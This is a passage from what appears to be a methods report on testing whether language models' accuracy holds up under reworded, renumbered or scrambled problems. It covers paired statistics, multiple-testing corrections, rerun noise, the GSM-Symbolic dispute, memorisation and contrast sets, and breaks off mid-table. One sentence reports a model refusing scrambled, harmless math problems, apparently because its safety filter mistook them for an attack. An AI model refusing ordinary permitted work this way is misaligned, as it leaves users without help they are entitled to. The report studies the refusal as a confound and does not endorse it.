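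Pairing each source item with its own variants also removes some noise, because an easy problem tends to be easy in both forms. If two sets of scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference between their averages. (Miller's worked example, which compares two models on the same questions, says that the reduction is a third, but his own figures give a half.)

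Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. Applied to accuracy drops, it says that detecting a true drop of δ with 80 per cent probability, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, takes about

n = 7.85 × s² / δ²

source items. If s is 0.35, detecting a 3-point drop takes about 1,070 items. A test with 100 items could reliably detect only drops of about 10 points or more, however many answers it collected.

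To calculate a clustered standard error for a single accuracy score, the tester subtracts the overall accuracy from each answer's score, adds up the differences within each item, and squares each total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the number of answers. For the 20 variants in the table, it is 15 percentage points, compared with 11 if the variants were independent.

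These formulas rely on the average being roughly normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points. When a test consists of variants, that advice applies to the number of source items, so 5,000 answers from 100 items are still a fairly small sample.

Resampling is more flexible because it also works for consistency and worst-case accuracy, which have less convenient formulas. The tester draws n items at random from the original n, allowing repeats, and keeps each item's source answer together with the answers to all its variants. The tester then recalculates the score, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. Resampling individual answers would bring back the original mistake, because it would split up answers that belong to the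 same item.

A mixed model is a regression that gives each item its own baseline difficulty. A basic version is

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × variant + uᵢ,

where "variant" is 0 for a source item and 1 for a variant, and uᵢ is a random effect that makes item i easier or harder than average. The coefficient β₁ measures the effect of the transformation. If it corresponds to multiplying the odds by 0.7, an item that the model solves 85 per cent of the time falls to 80 per cent, and one that it solves half the time falls to 41 per cent. The main advantage of a mixed model is that it can include other factors, such as the length of the text or the size of the numbers.

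The basic version assumes that the transformation changes the log-odds by the same amount for every item. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of studies on automatic short-answer marking, found that models with only a random baseline could give over-optimistic conclusions, because a system may be reliable on some items and unreliable on others. A second random effect lets the transformation's effect differ between items, but this requires several runs of each source item, because one right or wrong answer is little evidence of an item's baseline.

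Mixed models can also fail to settle on a reliable estimate. For this reason, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) fitted a separate mixed model to each of 2,000 resamples of whole templates in its re-analysis of GSM-Symbolic. For simpler comparisons, the Python library *evalci* (2026) handles paired scores, related questions and corrections for multiple tests.

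### Testing many models or transformations

If a transformation harms none of 20 models, testing each at the 5 per cent level will still produce one false alarm on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Testing every model on ten such transformations raises the expected number of false alarms to ten.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. The Holm–Bonferroni method provides the same protection but misses fewer real effects. It puts the p-values in order and compares the smallest with 0.05/N, the next with 0.05/(N − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. Here is how it works for five transformations:

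| Transformation | p-value | Holm–Bonferroni threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the people | 0.004 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| Change the setting | 0.011 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Reorder the sentences | 0.020 | 0.0167 | No |
| Change the units | 0.030 | 0.0250 | No |
| Change the font | 0.200 | 0.0500 | No |

Without correction, four of the five would count as significant. The ordinary Bonferroni threshold of 0.01 would leave only the first.

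Both corrections remain valid when the tests are related, which they usually are because every model answers the same items. For the same reason, 20 models that all show a drop are not 20 independent confirmations. If the variants in one sample happen to be slightly harder than their source items, every model may do worse on them, and testing for this requires new source items.

The number of tests includes comparisons left out of the final report. A tester who tries three metrics on ten transformations makes 30 comparisons, any of which could look significant by chance, so it is best to choose one main metric before running the model.

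### How often answers change when the input does not

A language model can give different answers to the same input because it normally chooses each word partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. Every study therefore needs to measure how often answers change when the same input is rerun. Without this baseline, a tester who finds that 14 per cent of answers change under paraphrase cannot tell whether the paraphrasing caused the changes.

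Setting the temperature to zero makes the model choose the highest-scoring word every time, but its output can still vary between runs. A server processes several requests together, and the mix of requests in a batch can slightly change the results of its arithmetic. According to *GYROval* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab ran one large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. When the lab used software whose results did not depend on the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that accuracy can change by a few points between reruns, especially for reasoning models, because an early difference can grow over a long chain of reasoning.

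The baseline variation between runs on identical inputs can be large compared with the effect under study. At temperature zero, *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct responses in about 24 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's runs on identical inputs and 57 per cent on altered inputs. The figures for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B were 9 and 27 per cent. Many of these distinct responses may express the same answer, so a tester should compare final answers instead of full texts.

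A model's accuracy can stay stable across runs while its individual answers change, because gains and losses can cancel out. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), the accuracy of three newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, had a standard deviation of less than 0.6 points over five runs. That figure doesn't measure how many answers changed, so the baseline for consistency has to come from comparing individual answers between runs.

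Worst-case accuracy is especially sensitive to rerun noise. If a model made a random mistake on 3 per cent of runs, with a different wrong answer each time, two runs on the same item would give the same answer about 94 per cent of the time. But the model would get all ten variants right for only 74 per cent of items, even if the differences between variants had no effect on it.

In DynaMath, GPT-4o repeated its first answer on 94.1 per cent of reruns. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence that randomness does not explain the low worst-case score, but randomness could still explain a good part of the gap between the average and worst-case scores. Their better evidence is that, on 21.8 per cent of questions, GPT-4o solved some versions and failed others on every rerun. One question asks whether the function |x − a| has a sharp corner at x = 0. GPT-4o repeatedly put the corner at zero even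 when the graph showed it elsewhere.

The fairest control is to run each source item as many times as it has variants, then calculate the same metrics on the reruns. If worst-case accuracy is 70 per cent over ten reruns and 45 per cent over ten variants, only the 25-point difference can be attributed to the transformation. The label-free error bound needs no adjustment, because two different answers to the same question cannot both be right, whatever made them differ.

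Temperature zero is not a good way to avoid the problem. If a small rewording lowered a model's chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly from 51 to 49 per cent, repeated runs at the normal temperature would show that almost nothing had changed. At temperature zero, the model would switch from always right to always wrong, and reruns would not reveal how small the change was.

Miller shows that lowering the temperature can also bias the score. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions, so that its average accuracy is 67 per cent. At temperature zero, the model always correctly answers the questions where its chance was above one half and always misses the rest, which raises its accuracy to 75 per cent. He recommends keeping the temperature at the setting being studied and averaging several runs.

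How many runs are worthwhile depends on where the uncertainty comes from. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise due to the choice of questions. Variants add a level between the two. With n items, m variants per item and K runs per variant, the variance of the average score is

A/n + B/(nm) + C/(nmK),

where A is the variance between items, B the variance between variants of one item, and C the variance between runs of one variant. Extra runs reduce only the last term, while extra variants reduce the last two. In the example with 100 items and 50 variants, the first term alone gives a standard error of 2.26 points, out of a total of 2.29. Almost all the remaining uncertainty is due to the choice of source items.

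## Ruling out other causes of a drop

Even when every variant has kept the target property and the accuracy drop is too large to be chance, the model may not be relying on a shortcut. The transformation may have changed something else that affects the score. Six causes are common:

- *Harder arithmetic.* The new numbers are larger, so the model makes more slips in calculations that it has set up correctly.
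- *Extra decoding work.* The model has to unscramble the question before it can start on it.
- *Awkward tokenisation.* Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and a common word is often a single token. Scrambled text breaks into many small pieces that the model has rarely seen together.
- *Refusals.* The model declines to answer, perhaps because the odd-looking text resembles an attempt to get round its safety rules.
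- *Answer-format errors.* The model gets the right answer but writes it in a form that the marking program misses.
- *Memorised originals.* The model saw the source items and their answers during training.

Memorisation makes the score on the source items too high, while the other five make the score on the variants too low.

### The GSM-Symbolic experiment

The best-known dispute over such explanations concerns *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 test problems from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, into templates and filled in each one 50 times, giving 5,000 variants. The researchers tested 25 models, beginning each prompt with eight worked examples. They read ten variants of every template and reread any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

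In one of the original problems, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, for a total of 62 toys. The answer is 14 balls. One variant takes the same steps to solve but has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and a total of 238 toys, so the answer is 90.

In the paper's table, 22 of the 25 models scored lower on the variants than on the 100 originals. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, fell from 88.0 to 82.1 per cent, and Google's Gemma-2-9B fell from 87.0 to 79.1. GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 95.0 to 94.9. Scores stayed close to those on the originals when only the names changed, and fell further when the numbers changed.

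Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the problems longer. Phi-3.5-mini scored 44.8 per cent on problems with two extra clauses, such as a further price band and a discount on a phone bill. In a third test, GSM-NoOp, they added a statement that was meant to be irrelevant. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and the added statement is that five of them are "a bit smaller than average". Some models subtracted these five kiwis from the total. GPT-4o scored 63.1 per cent on this test, and Phi-3-mini scored 18.0 per cent.

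From these results, the researchers hypothesised that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

The longer problems are weak evidence for this, because an extra clause changes the problem and gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Mirzadeh and colleagues also noted that scores on the longer problems varied more from one set of 100 questions to the next. But Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, point out that lower accuracy would produce more variation anyway. If a model has probability p of getting each of 100 independent questions right, the variance of the number it gets right is 100p(1 − p), which grows as p falls from near 1 towards one half. The claim therefore depends mainly on the basic variants and the irrelevant statements.

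### Larger numbers

Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the template for the toy problem cannot produce the original question. It allows totals between 100 and 500 and answers between 85 and 200, but the original values were 62 and 14. To gauge the effect, they measured how often two models got additions of various lengths right, then estimated each model's chance of getting all three calculations in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, it was 86.6 per cent with numbers close to the original ones and 82.1 per cent with the template's numbers. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's measured drop of 5.9 points. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. One template can't show how much of the overall drop is due to arithmetic, but it shows that the effect could be large enough to matter for some models.

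In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in Gemma-2-9B's solutions and found that 98.9 per cent were correct on GSM8K and 98.3 per cent on the variants. They concluded that arithmetic was unlikely to explain the large drops, especially on the longer problems. But if errors are independent, a model with these rates would get four calculations in a row right 95.7 per cent of the time on GSM8K and 93.4 per cent on the variants. Arithmetic could then account for about 2 of the 8 points that Gemma-2-9B lost.

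In 2026, Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the open-weight models and analyzed the results with mixed-effects models to account for the shared templates. Nineteen of the 20 did worse on the variants, and the average drop was 5.3 points. Only eight of the changes were statistically significant individually, and only the 20-point drop of Microsoft's phi-2 remained significant after correction for testing 20 models.

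They also found that the whole numbers in the variants were larger than those in the originals. At the point where the two distributions differed most, the gap between the shares of numbers below a given size was 12 percentage points. To measure the effect, they gave each question a score

γ = Σ log₁₀(n),

where the sum runs over the whole numbers written as digits in its text. The original toy problem scores about 5.1, and the variant with 238 toys about 7.4. When they added γ to the statistical model, four of the eight drops stopped being significant.

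They then used two prompts that asked the models to write a short Python function for each problem, so that the computer did the arithmetic. The table gives the results for the eight models. The last column shows, for the simpler prompt, accuracy on the variants minus accuracy on the originals.

| Model | Originals, usual prompt (%) | Variants, usual prompt (%) | Drop still significant after allowing for number size? | Change when writing code (points) |
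|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | Yes | +3.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | No | +2.4 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | No | −6.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.0 | 61.1 | Yes | −2.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | No | −4.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | Yes | +7.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 19.0 | 12.0 | No | −0.6 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | Yes | +3.9 |

A drop can lose significance after the adjustment even if number size explains only part of it. For Phi-3.5-mini, being a variant multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.33 before the adjustment and by 0.59 after it, so number size seems to explain a good part of the drop. For Gemma-2B, the figure moved only from 0.42 to 0.49. Its drop was already close to the significance threshold, so this small change was enough to make it non-significant.

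The drop for phi-2 persisted through two rewordings of the worked examples but disappeared when code prompts let Python do the calculations, which suggests that phi-2's problem was arithmetic. It's a little odd, then, that allowing for γ did not remove the drop. γ may be too crude, since it ignores fractions and the kind of calculation, or writing code may have helped phi-2 in some other way.

Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, are the best cases for the 2024 hypothesis. Their drops were significant only with the usual prompt, and number size did not explain them. Długosz and colleagues could explain the drops only as the models repeating patterns from their training data, though they add that extreme sensitivity to formatting is also possible. Llama-3-8B had a different problem. When the researchers reworded the worked examples, its accuracy on the originals fell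 from 55 per cent to 21 per cent or lower, and it often gave no answer at all.

Arithmetic errors cannot always be separated from reasoning errors, even in a single answer. Given the variant with 238 toys, Mistral-7B-Instruct first made an arithmetic mistake, adding 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148. Its next mistake was in its reasoning. It subtracted 238 from 158, got −80, and concluded that the question contained an error.

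Some of the original figures also look wrong. The 2024 table gives Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version the same average and standard deviation on the variants, although their scores on the originals differ by 17 points. Llama-3-8B and its instruction-tuned version also have identical figures on the variants, although their scores on the originals differ by 13 points. These look like copying errors. In the 2024 figures, Gemma-7B loses 24.4 points and Llama-3-8B gains 13.6, but in the re-run they lost 0.3 and 7.6. The apparent errors also affect Ivanova and colleagues' analysis, which used the published table. They found that three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better, but two of those four were Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B.

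### Statements that were not irrelevant

The drop on GSM-NoOp is too large to dismiss on these statistical grounds, and Ivanova and colleagues found it significant for every model. However, the added statements may not have been truly irrelevant.

Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release these problems, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a test with new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a statement meant to be irrelevant for each of 1,000 variants, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then rejected those with statements it judged a reasonable person might take into account, which left only 117. One rejected statement said that a review had changed three of a player's three-point baskets to two-pointers, which would plausibly change his score.

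Accuracy fell by about as much as in the original study on all 945 statements, but by 0 to 2 points on the 117 that passed, which was not distinguishable from zero for any of the three models tested. One model was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the difference cannot be due to better models. A second, more lenient judge passed 36 per cent of the statements, and the drop disappeared on those as well.

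A sample of 117 questions could easily be too small to show a drop of a few points, and strict judges may favour statements that are especially easy to ignore. But a drop of 30 points, like GPT-4o's in 2024, would have shown up. Most of the effect in the new test therefore came from statements that arguably changed the question, which makes them broken variants in this report's terms.

We can't tell how far this applies to the original problems. The statement about small kiwis looks irrelevant, since a small kiwi is still a kiwi. But another published example asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each, and a reader could reasonably leave the donated ones out of the calculation.

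### What survives of the original claim

In fairness to the 2024 paper, a non-significant drop may still be real. A test with 100 source items can reliably detect only large drops, and 19 of the 20 models in the re-run did worse on the variants. These 19 results are not independent, but they strongly suggest that the variants were harder for these models.

In reply to their critics, Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that someone who understands a school problem should solve it whatever the people in it are called. A model that gets the original right should therefore get every renamed version right, and Gemma-2-9B does not. Differences in arithmetic cannot explain this, because the numbers are the same. The standard is demanding, though, because the researchers ran nearly all the models at temperature zero, where a tiny shift in token probabilities can turn a right answer into a wrong one. They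 also accept that the drops are not statistically significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions.

The re-run covered only older models with up to 27 billion parameters. Singh and colleagues tested 14 configurations of more capable models and found that accuracy was on average 2.4 points lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. The gap ranged from 0.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 5.2 for GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning effort. So some gap remains, but these variants still contain the larger numbers, and the models may have memorised the original problems.

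The evidence suggests that many small models from 2024 did somewhat worse when the names and numbers in school problems changed, partly because the new numbers were larger. Difficulty with larger numbers is a real weakness, but a model with that weakness can still set up every problem correctly. The results never supported a general claim about language models, since even in the original study GPT-4o lost only a tenth of a point on the basic variants.

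### Originals that the model has seen before

GSM8K has been public since 2021, and Mirzadeh and colleagues themselves suggested that some models had trained on its test problems. Suppose a model can solve a share a of problems like these, and has also memorised the answers to a randomly chosen share m of the source items. Its accuracy on the source items is

m + (1 − m)a.

If it solves a share a of the variants, the accuracy drop is

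m + (1 − m)a − a = m(1 − a).

With a = 0.80 and m = 0.25, the drop is 5 points, although the variants are no harder than the originals. The variant score is then an accurate measure of how well the model solves unfamiliar problems. The drop cannot exceed 1 − a, so memorisation cannot explain a large drop in a model that solves nearly all the variants.

Memorised answers would also explain why changing only the names did little harm. The old answer is still correct for a renamed problem, but usually not for one with new numbers. Larger numbers would produce the same pattern, so the pattern does not help us choose between the two explanations.

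A better test is to write new problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,000 problems in the style of GSM8K, called GSM1k. Some models scored up to 8 per cent lower on these than on GSM8K. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K problems word for word tended to show larger drops, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. This suggests that some models had partly memorised GSM8K. Many of the strongest models showed little sign of this, and all the models could solve a good share of the new problems.

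*Excess Separability* (2026) notes that the new problems match the old ones on how many people solve them, the number of steps and the size of the answer, but could still be harder in some other way, which could also explain the gap. The paper proposes testing whether nuisance factors alone are enough to tell the two sets apart, which requires no language model scores. If accuracy is close to 50 per cent, the matching worked, at least for those factors.

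Singh and colleagues found a more direct sign of memorisation while checking their rewritten problems. In some of the rewrites that people rejected as faulty, the numbers had changed, so the recorded answer was wrong. Several models gave the recorded answer anyway. Singh and colleagues also rewrote problems from other datasets. Accuracy fell by about 5 per cent on a dataset from 2022 but did not fall on one from November 2025, which models had had little chance to memorise. The two datasets test different skills, so this comparison is only suggestive.

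### Scrambled competition problems

Changing the numbers in a problem can make the arithmetic harder, so Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, left the mathematics alone and scrambled the text. They used problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, and applied 13 transformations:

- Three alter the wording, for example by inserting "not not" before numbers and adjectives.
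- Three mix the problem with a second one, alternating lines, words or single characters.
- Three reverse the order of the sentences, the words, or the characters within each word.
- Four write the text in a pattern, such as a zigzag, the edge of a rectangle, or a grid read alternately left to right and right to left.

A script can reverse every transformation and recover the original problem. For every transformation except "not not", which needs no decoding, the prompt also included an explanation of the rule and an instruction to restore the text before solving the problem.

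The average drop in accuracy was 3 per cent for GPT-5.4, 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and as high as 54 per cent for the five open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by 52 per cent, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack. Claude's drop therefore had a different cause from the similar drop in the worst-affected open-weight model, and it is a poor measure of Claude's mathematical ability.

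The open-weight models' failures are also hard to interpret. The benchmark counts an answer as wrong if the model reaches a limit of 32,000 tokens. When the text was arranged around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved none of the problems, so it probably often reached the limit. Two other open-weight models scored zero when the characters of two problems alternated, which breaks up the words that their tokens normally represent.

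The clearest evidence that decoding affects scores is the gap between two of the grid patterns. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99 per cent when the text ran back and forth along the rows, but 65 per cent when it ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from decoding the text.

Whether this decoding is a nuisance or a second task depends on the claim being tested. Golikov and colleagues treat it as a nuisance. The prompt contains everything the model needs, and they say a person with pen and paper could easily decode the text. The drop counts against the claim that a model can solve competition problems in any readable form, and against the claim that it can follow a long set of instructions exactly.

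A model that fails to restore the problem has not attempted the mathematics. If it decodes each character correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, it will restore a 300-character problem perfectly only 74 per cent of the time. Most single-letter mistakes are harmless, but a wrong digit usually isn't. If the claim is about mathematical reasoning, the tester has to measure decoding separately. Renamed planning problems raise a similar question, but a model can use a new name without translating it back.

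Golikov and colleagues did not report how often the models restored the text correctly. Instead, they removed the decoding by putting several ordinary problems in one prompt and grading only the last. All the open-weight models did worse on the last problem as more problems came before it. The researchers concluded that a model's earlier reasoning interferes with its later reasoning. If so, a long decoding stage could lower the score even when the model decodes everything correctly.

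### Controls

Each of the following controls removes one possible cause of a drop, or at least shows how large it is.

*Asking for decoding alone* separates decoding and tokenisation problems from failures on the target property. The tester gives the model the scrambled text, asks only for the original, and compares the two with a program. Suppose a model restores 70 per cent of the scrambled problems and solves 90 per cent of the unscrambled ones. If it fails whenever it cannot restore the text, and the two abilities are unrelated, it should solve about 63 per cent of the scrambled problems. A score near 63 per cent would not be evidence of a weakness in mathematics. If the score is much lower, the tester can paste the restored text into a new conversation. If the model then solves the problem, decoding was probably interfering with its reasoning.

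*Matching the difficulty* of the new items to that of the source items rules out harder arithmetic and extra steps as causes of a drop. The simplest way is to choose number ranges in which the original values are typical. For the toy problem, Ivanova and colleagues suggested totals between 10 and 100 and answers between 4 and 40. The tester should also compare the number of steps and the length of the text. If the numbers have to be larger, the tester can let the model use a calculator or write code, but should allow the same help on the source items.

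*Using unpublished source items* prevents the model from having memorised the originals. The most informative design is to make variants of both published and new items. Suppose a model scores 92 per cent on published items and 84 per cent on their variants, but 85 per cent on new items and 84 per cent on the variants of those. If the two sets are equally difficult, about 7 of the 8 points lost on the published items reflect memorisation, and only 1 reflects the transformation. Items no longer count as new once someone publishes them or a model provider keeps them for training.

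*Showing that the variant is solvable from the same input* rules out damage that occurs between the transformation and the model. For example, reversing mathematical notation can create "\b", which some software reads as a backspace, deleting the character before it. Golikov and colleagues prevented this by adding spaces, and used scripts to confirm that they could recover every problem. The check should start from exactly what the model receives, after any images have been shrunk or long texts shortened. For a knot diagram, a conventional program can try to identify the knot from the same picture or code.

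Testing people on the same variants shows whether the variants are harder for any reader or only for the model. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026), people read programs and predicted their output. Their accuracy fell by 6.3 per cent when the order in which the program ran its steps was disguised, and by 9.4 per cent when the variables were also renamed. If a model's accuracy falls by a similar amount on the same programs, the drop is not evidence of a weakness specific to models. The comparison is only approximate, because people get tired and impatient in ways that models do not. Participants also need the same instructions as the model, and enough time.

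*Refusals and format errors should be counted separately.* Suppose a model refuses 400 of 1,000 variants, gets 540 right and gets 60 wrong. Its accuracy is 54 per cent if refusals count as failures, and 90 per cent on the questions it attempted. The second figure may be too high, because the model may have refused the hardest questions. The tester should report both, along with the refusal rate on the source items. Answers cut off by the length limit should also be counted separately, and rerunning a sample of them with a higher limit will show how many the model could have finished. Reading some of the answers that the program marked wrong helps to find format errors. Singh and colleagues found that simple rules for extracting the final number sometimes missed valid answers, and added a language model as a second marker.

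## Testing that the model still notices real changes

A classifier that outputs "trefoil" for every knot diagram passes any test that only checks whether its answer stays the same. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that no attack can change a constant classifier's answer, but the answer also stays the same when the input changes enough that it should be different.

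Ordinary accuracy is enough to detect a model this crude, but not one that has memorised a word problem and recognises it in any wording. That model answers every paraphrase correctly without solving the problem, so its accuracy drop is zero and its worst-case accuracy is perfect.

The tester therefore also needs *sensitivity tests*, in which a small change alters the target property, so the model's answer should change too. If the tester changes a number in the memorised problem, the model will probably give the old answer. A model that reasons should keep its answer when the question is paraphrased and change it when the meaning changes. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses both tests to separate memorisation from reasoning.

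### What the two tests show together

| | Answer follows real changes | Answer misses real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stable under harmless changes | The model behaves as if it detects the target property, at least for the changes tried | The answer is constant, memorised or based on something too coarse to register the change |
| Answer unstable under harmless changes | The model detects the property, but a nuisance factor also affects its answer | The model follows a nuisance factor instead of the property, or is guessing |

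The toy classifier that tells rings from trefoils by size belongs in the bottom right cell. Its answer changes when a ring gets bigger, but not when someone cuts the ring and ties it into a trefoil of the same size.

A model counts as following a real change only if it moves to the correct new answer, because a model that guesses at random between two labels will change its answer on half of all pairs, whatever the edit. Scoring each pair as a whole also helps. If the two members of each pair have different labels, a model that guesses at random and a model that always gives the same answer both get 50 per cent of the individual items right, but the first gets both members right on only 25 per cent of pairs and the second on none.

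*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) scores pairs this way in a test of misogyny detection in mixed Hindi and English, where the same slur may appear in an insult or in a criticism of the insult. Scores ranged from about 68 to 100 per cent. A frontier language model achieved the perfect score, which the paper describes as an optimistic ceiling.

The same flaw can show up in one test but not the other, depending on the source items. In another example from Jacobsen and colleagues, a classifier must tell which of two spheres a point lies on in 500-dimensional space. The spheres have the same centre, and their radii are 1 and 1.3. The classifier measures the distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the coordinates. It still gets almost every ordinary test point right, because those 10 coordinates usually contribute little to the distance.

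A stability test can move a point around the outer sphere until most of its distance from the centre lies in the ignored coordinates. The classifier then wrongly places it on the inner sphere. Moving a point around the inner sphere can't reveal this error, because ignoring coordinates can only make a point seem closer to the centre. But a sensitivity test can start with an inner point whose ignored coordinates are all zero and add √(1.3² − 1²) ≈ 0.83 to one of them. This moves the point to the outer sphere, but the classifier still places it on the inner one.

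### Invariance tests and directional tests

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models. Its *invariance tests* use edits that should not change the answer, while its *directional expectation tests* use edits that should change it in a known way.

One task was to decide whether two questions are duplicates. For an invariance test, a program replaced "Hillary Clinton" with "Nicole Perez" in two questions about whether she would go to jail. The answer should stay the same because the name changed in both. For a directional test, the program started with two duplicate questions about what India thinks of Donald Trump and changed the name to "John Green" in only one, so they were no longer duplicates.

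BERT and RoBERTa were both about 91 per cent accurate on ordinary test questions. BERT failed 12 per cent of these invariance tests but 35 per cent of the directional ones, and RoBERTa failed 9 and 30 per cent, so invariance tests alone would not have revealed the larger weakness.

Some directional tests are too lenient to catch an unresponsive model. When CheckList adds "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline, it requires only that the sentiment score not rise by more than 0.1. Google's commercial classifier failed 34.6 per cent of these tests in late 2019, but a model that gives every tweet the same score would pass them all. A stricter version would require the score to fall.

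### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts edit test items by hand, usually so that the correct answer changed. A *contrast set* is a group of edited items made from one source item. Because the edits are small, any shortcut in the source item usually remains and still points to the old answer.

For example, one expert changed "They demanded talks with local US commanders" to "They demanded talks with great urgency". The phrase beginning with "with" describes the talks in the original sentence and the demanding in the edited one. A parser, a program that works out the structure of sentences, therefore has to attach the phrase to "talks" in the original and to "demanded" in the edited version.

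The tested parser had scored about 96 per cent on a standard collection of sentences. On these ambiguous phrases it scored 64.7 per cent before editing and 46.0 per cent after, and it got both versions right in only 17.3 per cent of cases. If these figures all describe the same phrases, it got exactly one version right in 76 per cent of cases. A parser would produce this pattern if it chose its reading mainly from the words before "with" and largely ignored the words after it.

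Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, and the models' scores fell by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. For four of the datasets, they also tested themselves, each answering only items that someone else had written.

| Dataset and task | Model, original items | Model, edited items | People, original items | People, edited items | Sets the model got entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
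| IMDb: sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 77.8% |
| Perspectrum: whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 | 78.8% |
| Quoref: working out whom or what a text refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 | 29.9% |
| ROPES: applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 | 17.6% |

On film reviews, the model lost 9.6 points and people lost only 0.4, so harder reviews probably don't explain the model's drop. On Quoref, people lost 6.8 points, so some of the model's 15.1-point drop may have come from harder questions. The last column is calculated like worst-case accuracy, except that the correct answer can differ within a set.

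The experts needed only one to three minutes per edit for most datasets. Automating the edits is difficult because a program that reliably changes the correct answer usually has to be able to do the task. Gardner and colleagues advise against consulting a model while writing the edits, since this would tailor the test to that model's mistakes.

### Nearly identical inputs with different labels

A tester can also look for inputs that are almost the same but have different labels, as KnotBench does with look-alike knots. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) did this with sentences. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but mean different things. A program generated such sentences by swapping words of the same type, such as two place names, and keeping the results that sounded natural. It made paraphrases by translating sentences into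 German and back. Five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least four agreed.

BERT, trained on an existing collection of question pairs, scored over 90 per cent on that collection but only 33 per cent on the new pairs made from it. Always answering "paraphrase" would have scored 31 per cent, so BERT was treating nearly all pairs with the same words as paraphrases. That rule had worked in training, where about 80 per cent of such pairs were paraphrases. After also training on about 12,000 of the new pairs, BERT scored 85 per cent. A simpler model that only counts words did not learn from them, since it cannot distinguish sentences that differ only in word order.

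Sensitivity tests can contain broken variants too. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), human labels showed that some edits meant to change a review's sentiment had not changed it. A model that correctly keeps its answer after such an edit will look unresponsive. Two language models used as judges rejected 84 per cent of the failed edits but also half of the good ones.

The direction of the edit also matters, because a model that leans towards answering "false" will score higher when more of the claims are false. *NumPert* (2025) changed numbers in true claims to make them false. In one setup, OpenAI's o3 correctly classified 75.8 per cent of the original claims. Its accuracy rose by 9 to 15 points after four of the six kinds of edit and fell by more than 50 points after the other two. The rises are weak evidence of sensitivity, since a lean towards "false" could also produce them. Scoring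 each original together with its edited version would remove the advantage of that lean.

### Small edits that defeat the usual method

A model may notice that a problem has changed and still solve it in the old way. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, tested this with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a popular collection of American high school competition problems. Twelve PhD students made two versions of each:

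- The *simple* version can be solved by the same method as the original.
- The *hard* version looks almost as similar, but the original method no longer works.

The correct answer changes in both versions, so a model cannot succeed by repeating a memorised answer. The models had no access to calculators or code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the 18 models tested.

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
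|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
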